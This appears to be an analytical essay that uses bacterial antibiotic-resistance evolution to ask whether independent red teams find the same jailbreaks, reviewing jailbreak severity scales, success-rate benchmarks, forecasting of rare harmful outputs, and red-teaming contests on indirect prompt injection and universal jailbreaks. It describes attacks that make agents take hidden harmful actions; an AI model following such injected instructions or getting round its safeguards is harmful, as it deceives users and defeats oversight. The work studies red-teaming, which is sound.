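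They measured resistance as the dose at which one cell in 10,000 still forms a colony. The weakest of the 48 mutations raised this dose by about 6%. The strongest, G238S, which replaces the amino acid glycine at position 238 with serine, raised it 27-fold. A power law with α between about 1 and 2 fitted the resistance levels, and the data ruled out an exponential tail at the 95% level. Leaving out G238S made the estimated tail lighter, but still a power law.

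The theory is about reproductive advantage rather than resistance, so Schenk and colleagues also estimated each mutant's advantage at four doses, from 0.02 to 0.16 micrograms per millilitre. The distribution of advantages had a heavy tail at the three higher doses, but at the lowest dose its tail was no heavier than an exponential one. They think this is because no mutant can do better than survive every time. At a low dose many mutants come close to that limit, so their advantages are similar. At higher doses most mutants' advantages shrink, while those of a few stay near the limit.

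Das and Krug calculated P₂ from these advantages. At each dose, they also split the mutations at random into smaller sets and calculated P₂ for each set. At the lowest dose, P₂ was small, differed little between sets and was lower in larger sets. At the three higher doses, it was larger, differed widely between sets and did not clearly fall as the sets grew. For all the mutations together, the effective number was about half the actual number at the lowest dose, as an exponential tail implies. The effective number fell with each increase in dose.

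These results all agree with the theory, but the evidence is limited. With at most 48 mutations, Das and Krug could not distinguish a P₂ that stays level from one that falls slowly, so they could not tell whether α is below 1 or between 1 and 2. Their fitted α decreases as the dose rises, but they warn that measurement errors and the choice of method can affect the estimates.

The sets also all come from one enzyme. P₂ is high for sets that happen to include one of the few strongest mutations and low for the rest. The spread between sets therefore shows how much a single dominant mutation matters, but not how much separate enzymes or species would differ. Measuring that would require repeating the exercise on many enzymes.

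### Counting matches in replicate populations

These values of P₂ are calculations, and replicate populations test the pattern more directly. Schenk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 12 lines of bacteria evolved resistance to cefotaxime and ten acquired G238S first. Two of those lines chosen at random would both have G238S as their first mutation 68% of the time. With an exponential tail and 87 available mutations, two lines would share a first mutation only about 2% of the time.

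van Dijk, Hwang and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance*, ran a much larger experiment. They made three independent pools of randomly mutated TEM-1 genes. From each pool they drew four libraries, containing 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies of the gene, and exposed six replicates of each library to each of four doses of cefotaxime. All the doses were high enough for the 2012 measurements to suggest a heavy tail.

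About 32% of the 288 populations died out. Van Dijk and colleagues counted 453 mutations in the survivors, an average of 2.3 per population. G238S was the most common, and the three most common were all among the four strongest known. Das and Krug cite the experiment as a case where the mutation with the largest effect appeared in most replicates.

In many cases, all six replicate populations from the same pool of mutants ended up with exactly the same version of the gene. But because they shared their starting mutants, their agreement is weak evidence of how often independent searches would match. Populations from different pools are a better test because their mutations arose separately, and they agreed much less. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), average differences stayed below about 0.4 within a pool but ranged over nearly the whole scale between pools.

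van Dijk and colleagues also tested a very simple rule, that any library containing one of the three strongest mutations would end up dominated by it. If the rule were exactly right, the results would imply about 1.07 mutations per gene copy in the starting pools, give or take 0.32. Sequencing had given 1.5. The rule therefore comes close but misses something, probably that strong mutations in the same library sometimes compete.

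Contrary to expectations, larger libraries gave less repeatable outcomes when van Dijk and colleagues considered only the strong mutations. This seems to be partly because a large library occasionally contains a rare combination of mutations that beats G238S alone. In one pool, the largest library contained G238S with a second mutation, and this pair won at every dose, including one at which G238S alone could not grow. The other two pools had no such winner. Chance during selection also affected the outcomes. In the largest library of another pool, some replicates ended up with G238S and others with R164S, although both mutations were present from the start.

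### Where heavy tails turn up

TEM-1 could be unusual. Das and Krug surveyed measurements of beneficial effects in other organisms, and the main results are below.

| System | Where the tail was light | Where it was heavier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TEM-1 in *E. coli* | Lowest dose of cefotaxime | Higher doses, with α both above and below 1 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (bacterium) | Low dose of an antibiotic | High dose |
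| Influenza A (H1N1) | Without the antiviral oseltamivir | With oseltamivir |
| Hsp90, a yeast protein | Most environments | Cold, salty conditions, with α above 2 |
| *Pseudomonas fluorescens* (bacterium) | A range of environments | None reported |
| Two viruses that infect bacteria | The environment tested | None reported |
| A hepatitis C virus protein | The environment tested | None reported |

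Das and Krug see a common pattern in which the distribution broadens when the environment is new and challenging. The first four rows fit this pattern well, since in each the same system had a light tail in mild conditions and a heavier one in harsh conditions. But in an environment where the original strain of *P. fluorescens* did extremely badly, the beneficial effects followed a normal distribution, which has a very light tail.

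Some heavy tails affect matching less than others. When α is above 2, as for the yeast protein, P₂ still falls in inverse proportion to the number of mutations. The *P. aeruginosa* study used only 15 mutants, and Schenk and colleagues point out that it rejected an exponential tail without estimating how heavy the tail was. Das and Krug report an α below 1 only for TEM-1.

If the same pattern held for AI models, strengthening a model's safeguards would make most attacks fail while a few kept working, and independent red teams would find the same jailbreaks more often on well-defended models. This is only a guess based on the biology, but it can be tested.

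### Common mutations can beat better ones

Sun and Lind report that bacterial mutation rates range from less than one in a trillion per generation, for some deletions, to one in a thousand, for some duplications. Rates can differ tenfold or more even among single-letter changes of the same type in the same region.

Their main example is *P. fluorescens* growing in an unshaken tube, where oxygen is plentiful only near the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders colonise the surface. Sun and Lind estimate that about 500 mutations in 16 genes can produce them, with 2 to 120 per gene. Experimenters saw the rare routes only after deleting the common ones. The common routes generally confer no more fitness than the rare ones, so the weights can be very uneven even when the benefits are nearly equal.

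A test in a related species, *Pseudomonas protegens*, is one of the few direct checks on whether repeatability carries over to another system. The mutations occurred mainly in the same genes, but the hotspots, the sites that mutate unusually often, were different. A biologist who knew the first species well could have predicted which genes would mutate in the second, but not the exact mutations. This fits Das and Krug's warning about generalising from closely related systems, although it is based on a single pair of species.

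The most extreme case of repeatability comes from 20 HIV patients treated with a single drug (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022, *Towards evolutionary predictions*). In 19 of them, the virus became resistant within three months through the same mutation. Two of these patients picked at random would share that mutation at least 90% of the time.

We can't tell from a high rate of matching whether unequal mutation rates or unequal benefits caused it. Similarly, a jailbreak that every red team reports may be exceptionally powerful, or it may just be what everybody tries first.

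### When several mutations compete

Krug gives a way to check whether successful mutations are rare enough for the formula for P₂ to apply. The time a mutation takes to spread, divided by the average time between successful mutations, is about

2 × N × U × ln N

where N is the population size and U is the rate of beneficial mutations per individual and generation. The formula for P₂ needs this ratio to be far below 1. In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which has followed 12 populations of *E. coli* since 1988, it is about 2,000.

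With so many mutations spreading at once, one with a modest benefit usually loses. It spreads only while it is fitter than the population's average, and that average rises as fitter mutants multiply. Biologists call this competition clonal interference. It acts as a second filter that favours large benefits, so a mutation's weight is no longer proportional to its rate times its benefit.

Population size determines how strong this filter is. *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations* (Schenk, Zwart and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two mutations, one arising 100 times less often than the other. To win as often, the rarer mutation needs 100 times the benefit in a small population, but only twice the benefit in a population of about 200 million.

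They then evolved 72 small populations of *E. coli*, with an effective size of about 2 million, and 24 populations 100 times larger. All of them carried TEM-1 and faced gradually rising doses of cefotaxime for about 500 generations. The two groups gained similar numbers of mutations but different kinds. Mutations that made TEM-1 work against cefotaxime, such as G238S, appeared in 63% of the large populations and 8% of the small ones. The small populations were twice as likely to lose the TEM-1 gene. This deletion had almost no effect on fitness and spread only because it happened so often. The high rate was probably due to two identical stretches of DNA left over from building the experimental strain. The populations that lost the gene ended up about a tenth as resistant as those in which it improved.

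To explain these results, Schenk and colleagues (2022) fitted a simulation to them. In the fitted simulation, large deletions and duplications arose about 320 times as often as beneficial single-letter changes but gave only a third of the benefit. Multiplying rate by benefit, as if each mutation spread on its own, predicts about 110 large changes for each single-letter one. In the treated bacteria with normal mutation rates, single-letter changes were instead at least twice as common as large ones, so the prediction would have been badly wrong even though both rate and benefit were roughly known.

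Evolution was also more repeatable overall in the large populations, as the theory of competing mutations predicts. Single-letter changes recurred more in large populations, but large deletions and duplications recurred more in small ones. Two populations shared 34% of their mutations when compared by gene and 11% when compared by exact change.

Even very small populations can evolve the same changes if some mutations are common enough. In *Clonal Interference and Mutation Bias in Small Bacterial Populations in Droplets* (2021), *E. coli* populations of about 27,000 cells, each population in its own droplet, evolved in parallel at the gene level. Two kinds of mutation that presumably occur at high rates were responsible, and one of them probably didn't increase resistance. In a strain with a 30-fold higher mutation rate, rarer mutations with larger benefits spread.

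Two papers from 2026 extend this beyond *E. coli*. *Evolution of Ivermectin Resistance in the Nematode Model Caenorhabditis elegans* simulated drug-resistant worms. All resistance mutations were about equally likely to take over a population of 200, but those with larger effects tended to win in populations of 1,000 or 2,000. *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* adds that the connections between groups of bacteria matter. Mutants with large effects did best in large populations when all the groups mixed freely, but in small populations they did better in a star-shaped network.

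However, repeatability does not always rise with population size. *Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution* (2016) found the least agreement between populations at intermediate bottleneck sizes. Van Dijk and colleagues explain a similar result in *P. fluorescens* by saying that the smallest populations survived only if they had a mutation with a large effect, which made the survivors alike.

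### Hundreds of nearly identical strains

Das and Krug warned about closely related systems but did not say how closely related they must be for repeatability to carry over. The best evidence so far is from Petrungaro, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Function-specific epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories towards antibiotic resistance*. They used a robot to evolve 258 strains of *E. coli*, each lacking a different gene, for up to three weeks, with three replicates of each strain under each of three antibiotics.

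Most strains evolved resistance in the same way. In the 269 populations with usable sequences, the most frequently mutated gene under a given drug was mutated in up to 68% of populations, and the second most frequently mutated gene in over 50%. These figures probably understate the agreement, because Petrungaro and colleagues chose to sequence mainly strains whose resistance had developed unusually. However, they compared genes, and exact mutations would have matched less often.

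This doesn't contradict the theory, because in the theory each system gets a newly drawn set of rates, whereas a strain missing one gene keeps nearly all of its parent's rates. Similarly, an AI model with one new safeguard might keep most of its predecessor's vulnerabilities.

For a few strains, though, losing one gene changed the path to resistance completely. Without the gene *lon*, none of the four genes that usually mutate under the antibiotic nitrofurantoin mutated. Without *rodZ*, none of the six usual genes mutated under another antibiotic, mecillinam. Petrungaro and colleagues then deleted seven genes whose loss had changed the path from bacteria that had already evolved resistance in the usual way. For six of the seven, including *lon* and *rodZ*, resistance hardly changed. The usual mutations would therefore still have worked without those six genes, and it is unclear why the bacteria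 evolved differently.

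## Are a few jailbreaks really far more powerful than the rest?

The theory predicts frequent matches only if the rates at which teams find vulnerabilities have a heavy tail. For TEM-1, biologists approximated the corresponding rates by measuring how much each mutation helps the bacteria. This approach fails for jailbreaks because "powerful" can mean several things, and a jailbreak that is powerful in one sense may not be in another. It may work on nearly every attempt, work across many requests and models, unlock something very harmful, or be easy to find.

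The match probability, P₂, depends directly only on how easy each vulnerability is to find. In the earlier example with five vulnerabilities, P₂ is 0.415 whether the most harmful one is A, which 60% of teams find first, or E, which 5% find first.

A jailbreak's breadth, like its success rate, matters indirectly because it affects how soon a team notices that the jailbreak works. Suppose one jailbreak works on 200 of 1,000 harmful requests and another works on two. A team that tests each idea on one randomly chosen request is 100 times as likely to see the first succeed as the second. Severity has no such effect unless teams look for severe flaws, for instance because someone pays more for them.

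Most existing scores serve other purposes. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 by how many models and vendors they affect, how flexibly they work across subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. P₂ can't be calculated from these scores, even with one for every jailbreak of a model.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

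- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique in the first place.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly, but they may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database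 attack, like those in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, a critical jailbreak is 125 times as serious as a low one. But this is a choice about how to label jailbreaks, so showing that severity has a heavy tail would require counting how many real jailbreaks fall into each level.

Discoverability scores reflect how easily an attacker could get hold of a technique today, including by reading about it, whereas the theory requires a discovery weight, which is the chance that a team working alone finds the technique first. A published technique gets the full score even if its first finder needed months. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero even if the next team would find it within an hour.

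A jailbreak's severity can also change while the jailbreak and the model stay the same. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and its severity drops to CJS-0.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one security researchers use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

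### Easy finds that unlock little

A jailbreak of Fable 5 was apparently easy to find but not very severe. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. By 12 June the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and it imposed export controls. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies also reportedly jailbroke the model within days and apparently got information useful for cyberattacks.

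Anthropic then checked what the Amazon technique had unlocked. Many weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the one demonstration exploit in the report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The conclusion doesn't contradict the CNAS account, because information can be useful to an attacker even if it is also available elsewhere.

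The design of Anthropic's safeguards makes this kind of find likely. Its classifiers, automated systems that block risky requests, also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers unlocks something in the margin. Early finds on such a model may therefore be mostly minor, and two teams could find the same one without either coming close to a universal jailbreak.

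On a weakly defended model, a severe jailbreak can also be the easiest to find. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research group FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

### What an average success rate hides

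Testers often publish one success rate for a whole model. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, that chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

An average success rate of 1.4% is compatible with very different values of P₂. Suppose two teams each pick at random from the same 1,000 attacks until one works. If every attack succeeds 1.4% of the time, their first successes match once in 1,000 cases. If 14 attacks always succeed and the other 986 never do, the average is still 1.4%, but the teams match once in 14 cases.

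Two other measures have the same limitation. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a "Resilience Gap", the drop in a model's rate of safe answers when testers apply widely known jailbreaks. Since the testers start from known jailbreaks, the gap doesn't measure how hard those were to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) comes closer to measuring ease of discovery by estimating the cost of reliably jailbreaking each model. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. But these costs are per model, and P₂ would require a cost for each vulnerability.

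### The best of 100,000 queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how success varies from one query to another in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They wanted to use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query would be among a much larger number. They used the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that sending a query once produces the harmful output. Many queries that seem to fail have a p that is small but not zero.

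The method uses only the most successful queries. It converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

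Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the best query by the same factor, which is less than one. The table uses an invented model to compare this forecast with a pure power law. The two forecasts agree up to 1,000 queries by construction.

| Number of queries | Best success rate, Jones and colleagues' method | Best success rate, power law with α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
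| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | impossible |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which they could read directly from the model's output probabilities.

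The forecasts of the highest p were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been off by far more than 50. Forecasts of how often queries would exceed a given p were better, typically off by a factor of six or seven. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key information. The forecasts of the highest p in that test were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5.

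These results show that success rates can differ by orders of magnitude between queries from a single source, and that the best query's success rate keeps rising as the number of queries grows. They don't show that a few queries account for most of the successes. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one. In such cases the successes come from many weak queries, and two teams would rarely succeed first with the same one.

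The fitted formula also suggests that the tail should be heavy at low success rates and get lighter as they approach 100%. It implies that the fraction of queries with a success rate above x is proportional to (ln 1/x)^c, where c is −a. Near any given x, this falls like a power law with exponent α = c / ln(1/x). In the invented example c is 5.7, so α is about 0.4 near a success rate of one in a million, 1 near one in 300 and 2 near 6%.

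A weakly defended model, where many attacks succeed nearly 100% of the time, would therefore have a light tail in success rates, while a strongly defended one could have a heavy tail, as the TEM-1 results also suggested. This prediction comes from extending the formula, and Jones and colleagues did not test it.

Applying these results to vulnerabilities requires a further inference, because thousands of differently worded queries may exploit the same weakness. Jones and colleagues also note that real attackers adapt their queries to the model, while the generated queries in their study were not adapted. The upper tail also depends on who writes the queries. In one comparison, queries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher maximum p than those by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their maximum rose faster as the number of queries grew. Two red teams attacking the same model could therefore draw queries from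 different distributions.

### A power law made of hard requests

Power laws do appear in data on repeated jailbreak attempts, but they concern the opposite end of the distribution. If one attempt on a harmful request succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. For a whole set of requests, however, researchers had found a much slower pattern:

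−ln(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the discrepancy using earlier data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed did fall exponentially with the number of attempts. But some requests had such a low success rate per attempt, p, that they took a very large number of attempts to jailbreak. After 1,000 attempts, the requests not yet jailbroken are mostly those with p below about one in 1,000. If the fraction of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b, the fraction not yet jailbroken after k attempts falls as k^(−b).

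Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law in k appears if and only if the density of p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Attackers broke it on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no nearly impossible requests to slow the average down.

This tail consists of requests that are hard to jailbreak, and it contains no information about unusually powerful attacks. It also has almost no effect on P₂, because a request with a tiny success rate has a tiny discovery weight. Suppose that two teams compare the requests on which they first succeed, that they try all n requests equally often, and that the density of p is proportional to p^(b−1) from zero up to some maximum. Then for large n

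P₂ ≈ (1/n) × (b + 1)² / (b(b + 2))

The maximum cancels out, and at b = 0.5, P₂ is 1.8/n, slightly less than the 2/n that exponential rates give. With 159 requests, the teams would match about 1% of the time. Someone who mistook b for the tail exponent α would predict 50%.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that a log-normal distribution fits success rates across prompts better than a power law does. The two differ mainly at the extreme low end, where a log-normal has fewer nearly impossible requests than any power law. This difference matters to a developer who wants to know how long the last few requests will keep failing, but it has little effect on P₂.

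P₂ depends on the spread of success rates. In Biroli's fits to five models, the logarithm of the success rate has a standard deviation between 0.32 and 1.89. Under the log-normal formula given earlier, e^(σ²)/n, P₂ would be between 1.1/n and 36/n. But the formula allows success rates above 100%, and capping them at 100% lowers the upper figure to about 7/n. With 400 requests, two teams would therefore match less than 2% of the time, even on the model with the most uneven success rates.

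Jones and colleagues also tried a method they called log-normal, which forecast worse than their own. They applied the log-normal distribution to −ln p, not to the success rate itself as Biroli did, so this result doesn't count against Biroli's finding.

### Can a rate with a ceiling have a heavy tail?

Success rates cannot exceed 100%, which rules out a true power law. The effect of this cap can be large, as the drop from 36/n to 7/n shows. But a vulnerability's discovery weight also depends on how often a team's attempts involve it. Even if every known jailbreak of a model worked nearly every time, as on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, teams would still try some ideas far more often than others.

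Suppose success rates and the share of attempts that touch a given vulnerability both range from 0.01% to 100%. Discovery rates can then span eight orders of magnitude instead of four. Under a power law with α = 0.5, the ceiling would begin to matter at about 10,000 vulnerabilities, compared with about 100 if only success rates varied.

A wide range of rates isn't enough to make matches common. If 1,000 vulnerabilities had rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over those eight orders of magnitude, P₂ would be about 0.009. More than 50 of them would have rates within a factor of three of the maximum, so none could dominate. P₂ is high only when one or a few vulnerabilities have rates well above all the others, and we can't tell whether such a gap exists from the best and worst rates alone.

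### The missing tail exponent

None of the work described here gives a tail exponent for jailbreak discovery. Schaeffer and colleagues' b describes hard requests, and Jones and colleagues' a describes how success varies among generated queries. Using either number as α in the formulas would give a precise but meaningless match probability. It is still unknown whether a few vulnerabilities dominate jailbreak discovery.

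Estimating α would require the first jailbreaks found by at least three independent teams on each of many models. Some of this data may already exist, as Gray Swan reports 8.5 million red-teaming conversations and 19 public competitions. Someone would still have to decide which successful attacks in those records exploit the same weakness.

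## Do red teams find the same jailbreaks in practice?

Gray Swan has published a partial count of which participants found which attacks in one of its competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people attacked 13 AI models for a share of $40,000. They used indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. These count as jailbreaks here because a well-defended model should ignore them.

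Participants picked a model, whose name the organisers had disguised, and one of 41 scenarios, each with a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took the action and gave the user no sign of it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Such a contest is fairly close to a set of replicate populations, partly because the prizes give people a reason to keep their discoveries secret.

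### Broad attacks with a single author

Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that work on many targets with only small changes. They converted the text of each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and linked any two attacks with a similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Attacks joined by such links formed a cluster. Five clusters covered at least three scenarios each:

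| Cluster | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Mean similarity | People who supplied them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.920 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.829 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.991 | 1 |
| 5 | 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.845 | 9 |

Cluster 1 worked in about half of the scenarios and on nine of the 13 models, yet only one person supplied it, which suggests that people rarely find the same broad attack. We can roughly estimate how rarely. Suppose that about 50 participants searched seriously, and that each of the other 49 had the same independent chance of producing an attack in cluster 1. If that chance had been 6% or more, at least one of them would have produced one at least 95% of the time, so the chance was probably lower. With a chance below 6%, two particular participants would both find such an attack in fewer than four contests out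 of 1,000.

Cluster 5 was easier to find but worked in only three scenarios. With just five clusters, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the earlier point that a jailbreak's discovery weight has no fixed relation to its effect size.

However, the counting method makes it hard to see when two people found the same attack. Dziemian and colleagues removed identical texts aimed at the same model and scenario before the analysis, so if two people had submitted exactly the same attack, only one copy would have remained. The clustering also appears to have covered a sample of 2,679 successes, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, so a second person's version of an attack could have been left out by chance.

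The requirement of three scenarios matters even more, because the table would omit an attack that 30 people found independently if it worked in only one scenario. The requirement also favours people who reuse a template. Prizes encourage reuse, since they give contestants good reason to try a working attack everywhere before looking for a new one.

Finally, the similarity score compares wording, so two people's attacks on the same weakness may well score below the 0.8 threshold if they are worded differently. With a lower threshold, some of these attacks would count as matches.

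Shared knowledge could distort the results in the opposite direction. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants may have arrived at similar templates because they already knew the same techniques. This could explain cluster 5, in which case its nine suppliers did not discover their templates independently.

The table is therefore decent evidence that the broadest templates were each found by only one participant, but weak evidence that the same is true of the vulnerabilities behind them, because other participants may have exploited those vulnerabilities with texts that look quite different.

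### The same contest counted by strategy

Comparing strategies instead of wording gives a different result. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to help sort the attacks into 27 strategies and label each attempt with about four of them on average. The most common strategy appears in about half of all attempts.

Their counts give a match probability of about 7%, which is the chance that one random label from each of two random successful attacks is the same. The effective number of strategies is therefore about 14, roughly half of the 27. Since most attacks have several labels, two random successes share 1.3 strategies on average. Almost any two red teams would overlap on this measure, so such an overlap is uninformative.

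The strategies differed far more in how often participants used them than in how often they worked. The least successful strategy worked in 1.6% of the attempts that used it and the most successful in 4.3%, a factor of less than three, but participants used the most popular strategy 120 times as often as the least popular one. As with the common mutations in *P. fluorescens*, discovery rates depend more on how often people try a strategy than on how well it works, and here frequency accounts for nearly all of the variation.

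This comparison probably understates how much the strategies differ in power. Each strategy's success rate is an average over good and bad attacks. Most attempts also have several strategy labels, so a strong strategy raises the rates of the weaker ones used alongside it.

### Fifty people did most of the work

The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. The contest was therefore closer to 50 serious searches and many brief ones than to 464 searches of equal length.

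Measuring agreement requires comparing people rather than attacks. If those 50 participants had all been equally productive, two successes picked at random would come from the same person about 1.5% of the time. Some were surely more productive than others, so the true figure is higher. Two attacks by one person will often look alike, but this similarity doesn't show whether a second person would have found them.

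Reuse also makes the number of successes a poor measure of the number of discoveries. For several models, successes began to accumulate faster partway through the contest. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this happened because someone had found an effective attack and participants then applied it repeatedly.

### Strong attacks work on weak models, but rarely the reverse

Red teams often test different models, and a developer may want to know whether a jailbreak found on another model will work on its own. To measure this, Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 sampled attacks on all 13 models and two others.

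Attacks transferred much better from robust models to weak ones than the other way around. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

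A team that attacks a weak model will thus mostly find vulnerabilities that a team attacking a strong model would not report. The weak model has the strong one's vulnerabilities too, since the Opus attacks work on it, but it also has many easier ones, which make up most of what a team is likely to find.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection is a simpler explanation for at least part of the effect. An attack that works on Opus 4.5 has overcome stronger defenses than one that works on Qwen, so it should also work better on most other models. The 44 attacks may also come from a small number of skilled people. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, so some of the transfer was already present before the experiment began.

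Matches are also hard to count because attacks often failed when rerun on the same model they had worked on. Even on the Claude and GPT models, where reruns succeeded comparatively often, many attacks did not work again. If an attack works half the time and two teams each try it once, both will see it succeed in only a quarter of cases, so their reports will understate how often they had the same idea.

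### An earlier and larger contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a bigger contest on the same platform. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded over 62,000 times. Every model failed at least once in every scenario.

As in the later contest, attacks that worked on robust models worked on many weaker ones. Zou and colleagues also found that models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. This fits the earlier suggestion, based on the *E. coli* strains that each lacked one gene, that a new model may keep many of its predecessor's vulnerabilities.

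One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Variants of one general strategy led to successes on all models and in all scenarios. Any two competent teams would likely find the same jailbreaks if jailbreaks were compared only by general strategy.

The clusters in this contest cannot show how often people matched on a single target. Zou and colleagues wanted to measure how widely an attack works, so they linked only attacks aimed at different scenarios. If two participants broke the same scenario with nearly the same words, their attacks would not have been linked. Zou and colleagues also required a similarity above 0.9, which is stricter than the later threshold.

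Part of the $171,800 prize pool rewarded the total number of successful attacks, while other parts rewarded speed and first breaks. Rewarding totals encouraged people to reuse attacks, and rewarding speed presumably encouraged them to start with attacks they already knew. Zou and colleagues say the variety of prizes was meant to attract diverse strategies, but the contest had no comparison group with different prizes.

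### Bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Unlike these contests, bounties usually pay for only one kind of finding. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer can learn little from such an offer about how often people find the same narrow jailbreak, because participants have no financial reason to report one.

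In an earlier public test, in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a classifier-protected model to answer questions at eight levels. Four participants passed all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The other three used less general methods, so the participants who passed did not all use the same jailbreak.

According to CNAS, by January 2026 testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's improved classifiers in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, although they had found narrower ones.

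By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In February 2026, it published an automated technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. In April, the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to CNAS.

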